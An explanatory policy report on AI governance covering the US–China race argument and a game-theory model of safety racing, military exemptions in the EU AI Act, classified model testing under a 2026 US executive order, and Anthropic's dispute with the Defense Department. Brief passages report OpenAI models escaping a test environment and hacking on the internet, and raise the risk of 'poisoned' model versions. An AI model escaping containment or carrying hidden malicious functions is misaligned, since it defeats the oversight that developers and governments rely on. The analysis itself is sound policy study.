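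Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation. A British programme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut their approval time by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that better regulation can reduce delays, but a company that faced no review would presumably be faster still. And 9.9 months is longer than any of the 2026 estimates of the American lead. If the United States licensed AI models at that speed and China did not, the third premise would be true.

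Defenders of light regulation also worry that small rules tend to grow, as *Contra Scott* says they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Alexander instead takes September 11 as evidence that governments overreact to disasters, so a modest rule that prevents one may spare the industry much heavier regulation.

Some safety rules could even help the United States stay ahead of China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models' weights, and that protection also keeps out Chinese spies. *Contra Scott* replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars. Alexander thinks selling advanced chips to China would shrink the US lead far more than any of these rules would. In Anthropic's testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) likewise calls access to chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China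 catches up.

### A model of the race

Most of these estimates concern a single country's rules. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead uses game theory to work out how much safety several competing teams would choose.

In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, which only that team knows. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* builds the AI first. That AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

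A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. If it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. The chance that all the other teams have lower capabilities is x^(n−1), so the expected cost is ε × x^(n−1). But the team may also overtake a rival that was just ahead. That raises its chance of winning by ε(n − 1)x^(n−2)/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the cost and the benefit are equal:

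s × e × (n − 1) = x × (1 − s′)

If safety is a fixed fraction *k* of capability, this becomes k × e × (n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for *k* gives:

s = x / (ne − e + 1)

The most capable team always wins. On average, the highest of *n* such random numbers is n/(n + 1), so:

disaster risk = 1 − n / [(n + 1)(ne − e + 1)]

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety 1/3, so the risk of disaster is 0.67. With five teams and the same enmity, each sets its safety at a fifth of its capability. The winner's capability then averages 5/6 and its safety 1/6, so the risk is 0.83. If the five teams reduce their enmity to 0.2, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1.8. The winner's safety then averages 0.46, and the risk falls to 0.54.

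Lower enmity therefore helps more in this example than fewer teams. It cuts the risk by 30 percentage points for five teams, while going from five bitter rivals to two cuts it by 17. What the teams know about each other also matters:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
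| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are, because teams that know they are weak have more reason to gamble. Once teams do know their own capabilities, sharing that information with each other can reduce the risk if they are on fairly good terms. This is mildly encouraging for talks between governments, which can't prevent developers from knowing how capable their own models are.

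Governments could also lower the effective enmity by agreeing to share the winner's gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a similar agreement to the model, in which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two bitter rivals pledge half the prize and each considers the donation 20% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the risk of disaster falls from 0.67 to 0.57. The rivals would need to trust each other, though, because a winner with very powerful AI might be able to break the promise.

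### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would be uncertain about each other's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their choices over time. The model also has no inspectors, and its disasters harm everyone equally. Its probabilities follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

The race argument depends most on the assumption that safety greatly slows development, so that a team taking every precaution gives up as much speed as separates the best possible team from the worst. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 10 and full safety still takes away 1, the risk with two bitter rivals falls from 0.67 to about 0.01. So if Alexander is right that safety requires little sacrifice, developers have little to gain by skimping on it, and a government has little to gain by letting them.

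The model has no safety laws either, but one is easy to add. Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.9, China has 0.6, and the enmity between them is 1. Without rules, they choose safety levels of 0.45 and 0.3, which give them scores of 0.45 and 0.3. The United States therefore wins and has a 45% chance of avoiding disaster.

If Congress requires a safety level of 0.55 and China doesn't react, the American score falls to 0.35, which is still enough to win, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 55%. If Congress requires 0.7 instead, the American score falls to 0.2, China wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster is only 30%.

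A country that is ahead can therefore adopt some safety rules and stay ahead, so the race argument applies only to rules that would use up the whole lead. To tell which rules would do that, the government has to know how big the lead is, and the highest 2026 estimate is three times the lowest.

### Is losing the race worse than an accident?

If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter once China had pulled away, then the enmity in the model is at least 1. Safety rules can still be worthwhile when it is exactly 1. Suppose that with weak rules the United States has an 84% chance of getting to a decisive ability first, and a 10% chance of a catastrophic accident if it does. Its chance of getting there first without an accident is 0.84 × 0.90, or 75.6%. Strict rules that halve the chance of an accident to 5% would improve those odds as long as the chance of getting there first stayed above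 79.6%, a drop of just over four percentage points.

Whether competition justifies weaker safety rules depends on how well the rules work. If they only reduced the chance of an accident from 10% to 9.5%, they would be worth giving up less than half a percentage point. *Contra Scott* doubts that all the proposed rules are useful and asks, for example, what testers are supposed to achieve by attacking a model. But it supports some testing before release and protection for whistleblowers.

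Some people might consider a Chinese victory worse than a disaster, which would put enmity above 1. That could be reasonable for a limited disaster, such as an accident that destroys a few power stations, but it is much harder to defend if the disaster kills everyone, Americans included. Officials who consider defeat infinitely bad would reject any safety rule that slowed them down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which players race this way however large the potential catastrophe.

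Another defence of racing is that a country with a large lead could stop to make its AI safe. Trump said that winning would itself help to address the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object that a race leaves researchers less time to study the models at each level of capability, so capabilities are more likely to get ahead of what anyone can develop safely. To make up for this, a country would have to stop at the right moment, just when its officials felt closest to winning. It would also need to notice the danger in time, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

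Abiri adds that developing a dangerous ability first does not keep it from an enemy. If a new American model can help design a biological weapon and a comparable model is available for download half a year later, the race has exposed everyone to the danger sooner. A few months' lead could still be valuable if the government used it to prepare defences, but the government would first have to test the model and learn of the danger.

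### Would China accept limits?

Abiri gives several reasons for doubting it. The United States and China are both wary of limits that might restrict them more than their rival. The United States has rejected proposals for a global pause, arguing that authoritarian states would ignore it, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress in AI. At the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, the only binding commitment governments made was to meet again.

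But China does restrict its own AI companies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Abiri cites, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls China's 2023 rules for generative AI "quite heavy-handed" and reports that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. China's leaders are evidently willing to slow AI down for some purposes, though the rules are partly about political control and the government could drop them at any time.

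It is also unclear whether a rational government would always refuse to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. The danger depends on how far the leader's capability has outpaced safety research. When the danger is moderate, each company does what it expects the other to do, so there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both hold back. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all favour restraint. The same reasoning could apply to governments, in which case insisting that China will never cooperate could help make that true. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that countries might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

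Whether the fifth premise matters depends on the rule. The United States can require disclosure or incident reports without China's agreement, because these requirements impose so little burden. A long pause depends more on China's participation. Alexander points out that even Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a pause, mainly wants an international treaty that China would also sign. Fudan University similarly argues that Anthropic's proposed coordinated pause would be viable only if it included both American and Chinese developers.

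Each side would also need to confirm that the other had complied. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's condition that participants "can verify that the others have actually stopped" and calls the plan an extremely complex form of arms control. Inspectors could monitor compute, and they would not need to catch every violation immediately. If a violator needed a year to gain a dangerous advantage, inspections every three months would probably be enough.

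Verification will become harder as training gets more efficient. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that now takes a month to train on 100,000 H100 chips would need only about 3,700 chips and 4 megawatts of power after three years. The Council on Foreign Relations also lists lack of time as an obstacle, although Anthropic points out that the world has built verification systems for other complex technologies.

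Other countries could spoil an agreement too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects presumably have far too little computing power to compete, but efficient training would help them as well.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. They also agreed to speed up work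 on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The two names differ little in meaning, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither announcement commits anyone to limit, test or inspect a model.

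EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next round of talks was due on November 17. Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. But the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, what would count as serious, or what would happen after a warning. It was therefore unclear whether the United States would have to report an AI agent that escaped a test environment, as one did at OpenAI. If either government reported an embarrassing incident of its own, the other would have some reason to trust it with a stricter agreement.

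## What do security exemptions and classified testing remove from public rules?

Governments can adopt AI safety rules without applying them to their own military and intelligence services. One way is a security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity from a law. Another is to test AI models in secret, so that outsiders can't tell what the tests cover or whether anyone acts on the results. European governments have relied mainly on exemptions, while the United States has moved towards classified tests.

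### The European exemptions

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) contains the security exemption. The act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, even when a state hires a private company for security work. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system that never enters the EU market is also exempt if its output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

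Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives the legal reasons for the exemption. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had little power to regulate it. The recital also says that international law is a more appropriate framework for military uses, particularly lethal force.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, because the Council's 1949 statute keeps the organisation out of defence matters. The exemption for national security is weaker. A country does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

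Exempt agencies still have to obey other laws. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the ruling came eight years after the first applicants complained in 2013. The AI Act, by contrast, makes developers of high-risk systems look for problems before anyone uses the systems.

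### One model for hospitals and armies

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model in the EU. A hospital builds it into a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and an army builds it into a system that suggests targets.

| Duty under the AI Act | Hospital's system | Army's system |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer documents it and, if it is powerful enough, tests it for large-scale risks | Applies | Applies, because the developer also sells the model to civilians |
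| Whoever builds the system manages its risks and provides for human oversight | Applies | Does not apply |
| Whoever uses the system monitors it and reports serious incidents | Applies | Does not apply |

The hospital's duties are not urgent because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026).

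Under Recital 24, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the act, but the act does not restrict the army's military use of it. If the army lends its system to a civilian rescue service after a flood, the rescue service must make sure the system complies with the act. Police forces are not exempt, because law enforcement does not count as national security.

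The law is less clear when a developer retrains a model so that it no longer refuses to help with violence, and sells that version only to the defence ministry. A targeting system built on it would be exempt, but the model itself might not be, because Article 2(3) refers to AI "systems" and the act's duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. Whether or not the model is exempt, tests of the civilian version would reveal little about how the retrained one behaves.

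The developer and the ministry first judge whether a use is exclusively military, and no official has to certify their judgement. A regulator can dispute it, and a court makes the final decision. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about telecoms companies that had to give data to British intelligence agencies, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The AI Act's exemption is broader than the one the court interpreted because it expressly includes private contractors. Judges could still ask whether a purpose was exclusively military, but only if someone outside the ministry found out about the use.

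The exemption also removes a source of information about the civilian model. If the army discovers that the model sometimes mixes up similar numbers, the hospital probably has the same problem. The hospital would have to report a serious incident, but the act does not require the army to warn anyone.

### Arguments about the exemptions

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that policymakers have worried too much about whether AI could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons and too little about how armed forces already use it, including for surveillance and selecting targets. Commercial models are trained on personal information, so they may help any user, including a hostile state, identify and track people. An army that builds on a commercial model also gives attackers new ways into its own systems. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker conclude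 that military AI and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

Using separate models for the army and the hospital would make the European exemptions much easier to apply, because the act would cover only the hospital's. But the army would lose the benefit of civilian testing, and it would have to pay for its own model or accept a worse one.

The best argument for the exemptions is that civilian regulators are the wrong people to supervise armies. Most lack security clearances and knowledge of combat, and a public register of military systems would help enemies. Military systems are also subject to other rules. For example, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether new weapons would break international law. And if the EU had tried to include defence, governments might have rejected the whole AI Act, including its protections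 for civilians such as hospital patients.

These are good reasons to keep civilian inspectors and public registers away from military systems, but they do not explain why an army should have no duty to test a system as thoroughly as a hospital must. The weapons reviews only partly fill this gap, because they assess whether a weapon is lawful, and governments do not have to publish them.

If international law should govern military AI, much depends on what governments agree at the United Nations. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed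 a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The EU therefore left military AI to a body of law that will have no specific rules on autonomous weapons until at least late 2028. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But even a strong agreement might not cover the army in the example, because the system may not count as an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each target it suggests.

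### From compulsory reports to classified tests

The United States used a security law to create its first compulsory federal reporting rules for frontier models. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and what their own safety tests had found. These reports were not public.

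Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order. O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* that the new order's stated aim was AI "free from ideological bias". Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described a race for global dominance and called for dismantling unnecessary regulation.

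The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model Mythos was extremely good at finding flaws in software. Criminals or hostile states could use such a model to break into banks or power companies. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, credits small banks' fears about cyberattacks with drawing in Treasury Secretary Bessent. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The result was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. (A memorandum issued a few days later covers the government's own military and intelligence use of AI.)

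| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 training operations | Above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of human control | Cyberattack |
| Force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| What officials receive | Results of the company's own tests | The model itself |

The later order is narrower and weaker in most respects, but testing a model is better than reading a company's account of its own tests. Voluntary access and classified testing both had precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine models before release, and that October Biden told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Trump's administration kept the institute under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation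 (CAISI).

### How the order changed before Trump signed it

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some executives were already flying to Washington. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had all spoken with Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that the order could get in the way of that lead.

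The signed executive order is nearly identical to the leaked draft, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, identifies two notable differences. Under the signed order, officials would have to consult the Commerce Department, and the government would get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, instead of up to 90 days as in the draft. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

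Company opposition probably helped shorten the window, since industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow their releases. But there were other reasons. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be reviewing about six models at any time under a 90-day window, but only about two under a 30-day window. It was also unclear whether companies could share models with allied countries' testers during the American review.

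By Raschka's estimate, a ninety-day testing window would have used up the whole American lead over China, although testing before release delays sales more than research. Testers had reason to want the longer window. Some outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, according to Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*.

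The May draft already described the scheme as voluntary, before the last-minute calls, and contained the same clause against mandatory licensing. If companies persuaded officials to drop the idea of an "FDA for AI", they did it earlier.

### What section 3 says

Section 3 of the White House's Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the testing rules. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

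It isn't obvious which determination this means. Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the director do both.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, a threshold based on ability can catch a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently. But the ability threshold is classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether a model is above it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the public also has no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on a federal standard.

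Under Section 3(b), developers may choose to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help select the trusted partners that will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The section does not require developers to fix problems that government testers find, or to delay a release because of them.

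Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would make NSA review compulsory, with penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Just Security, a legal publication, argues that Trump could not have created a licensing system anyway without authority from an existing or new law.

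The clause also does not limit officials' other powers, because section 5 preserves any authority that the law already gives an agency. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who thought the scheme had turned into licensing could not sue to enforce section 3(c). The developer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers under some other law.

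### Is the testing really voluntary?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its Mythos and Fable models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

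The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a company that has just watched the government force a rival's models offline cannot freely refuse a request. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, and that group is much more sympathetic to the technology industry. Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to make the model widely available, though the company could have had its own reasons to release it cautiously.

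Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of government records that lists 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first message is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the finished framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

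If these critics are right, the order is much stronger than its text suggests. But an informal licensing system gives companies few of the protections of a formal one, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration could use the same power to favour companies it likes or to demand changes to a model's output on politics.

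### What the government has kept secret

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on August 4 to discuss the framework for evaluating AI models, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

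Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30, it refused to release any part of 30 more records, which total 60 pages. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

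Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. Attackers could learn from published hacking tests, and a list of companies with early access to Mythos would show thieves where to look for it. The government also says it drew the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists.

None of these reasons requires hiding how a developer applies, who may become a trusted partner or what happens if a model does badly. Chilson, who generally favours light regulation, told Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP* that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. The administration's defenders cite national security and point out that the framework is still changing. But agencies often publish rules and revise them later, and developers cannot prepare for requirements they haven't seen.

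Five Democratic senators proposed a reasonable compromise in August, when they asked the administration to explain its process in a public letter, with a classified annex if necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests another, which is to keep the hacking tests classified but publish a measure of compute or ability so developers know whether to expect a review.

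### Did security concerns expand testing or narrow it?

Security concerns best explain why Order 14409 exists. The administration had spent a year removing AI rules, and an Axios source said the president "just hates regulation", yet the order gave an intelligence agency a formal role in checking commercial models. Arguments about bias or consumer protection had not led to anything similar. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wrote before Trump signed the order, considered even a voluntary process better than improvised access through back channels.

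The same concerns also explain the order's narrow scope. Mythos had alarmed officials because it could find flaws in software, so they designed a test for cyber ability. Bearman argues that the government should also consider biological, chemical and nuclear risks, as well as models that speed up AI research. CAISI may assess some of these risks, since its responsibilities include biological and chemical weapons. But its tests are voluntary too, and they do not determine which models the order covers.

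The order ties early access to a planned release, which leaves another gap when models do damage during a company's own tests. During OpenAI's tests in July, two of its models escaped from a closed environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to an analysis by Hugging Face, the company they broke into. The order was meant to address this kind of risk. In June, Joe O'Brien had recommended that the NSA also consider models that companies never intend to release.

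Security concerns do not explain the framework's exemption for open-weight models. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can restrict access to it, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that open models match the cyber abilities of the best closed models within six to seven months, so the exemption may only postpone the danger. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had commercial reasons to want the exemption, and Jensen Huang met Trump, Bessent and the commerce secretary the week before the August meeting. That timing is suggestive but does not show that Huang asked for the exemption. A practical explanation is that the best open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to submit them voluntarily to the NSA. Officials told the industry that they might include open models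 later.

Large companies have had more influence over the framework than anyone else outside the government. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The rule may well be sensible, but smaller companies and independent researchers had no comparable chance to object. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

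### Adding independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed in October to place an intermediary between AI developers and the NSA. The Defense Department would choose qualified federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the relevant agencies. They don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no financial stake in whether a model counts as covered. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision.

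The proposal would add time and cost, but it would give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch technical mistakes without publishing the benchmark. It would do less to limit political favouritism. The centres depend on government contracts, several of them from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might readily tell the agency that a test is faulty, but would find it harder to complain publicly that officials had ignored a good test.

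Leicht prefers evaluators outside the government, partly because intelligence agencies can use secrecy to argue that only they have the expertise to supervise AI. Outside evaluators could speak more freely, but they often depend on developers for access, and METR had to let Anthropic redact much of its evidence. It might work better to combine the two, with government research centres running the classified cyber tests and private evaluators, guaranteed access by law, examining risks that need less secrecy.

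Under the Federation's other, simpler proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency that houses CAISI, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital network or a small power company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model that finds flaws in its software. If officials rejected it but accepted a better-connected competitor, it could cite the published criteria in a complaint.

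## What happened when Anthropic refused some military uses of its model?

Safety laws largely exempt military AI, so a developer's contract with an armed force can be the main AI-specific limit on how that force uses a model. Anthropic's terms banned two military uses of Claude. When the company refused to lift the bans in early 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department could do so.

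### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

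Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. These customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model might pick a target and launch a strike on its own. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

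In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded draft wording by email for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

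On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed a model that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

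Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

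### Two laws with different wording

Hegseth relied on two laws, each of which lets officials exclude a supplier from certain government technology.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" it |
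| Notice to the supplier | The law itself requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

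Because of the last row, Anthropic had to file two cases, and it filed both on March 9. The courts also had some room to interpret the wording differently. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy working in secret, while "any person" and "manipulate" could more easily describe a supplier that acts openly.

### The California ruling

On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier publicly insisting on contract terms.

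The government's evidence was also weak. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that an installed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department approves it. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a secretly "poisoned" future version, but any AI supplier could try to deliver a poisoned model.

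Lin found serious problems with the procedure too. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's regulations give that job to its intelligence under secretary. He finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth was supposed to discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, but did not.

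Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. To defeat this claim, the government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without criticising anyone. Lin was not persuaded that it would have. The two bans had been in force for two years without causing a security concern. In his memo, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before imposing the penalties, since nothing urgent had prevented this.

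In the ruling, Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no law had authorised Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure the model would perform as needed.

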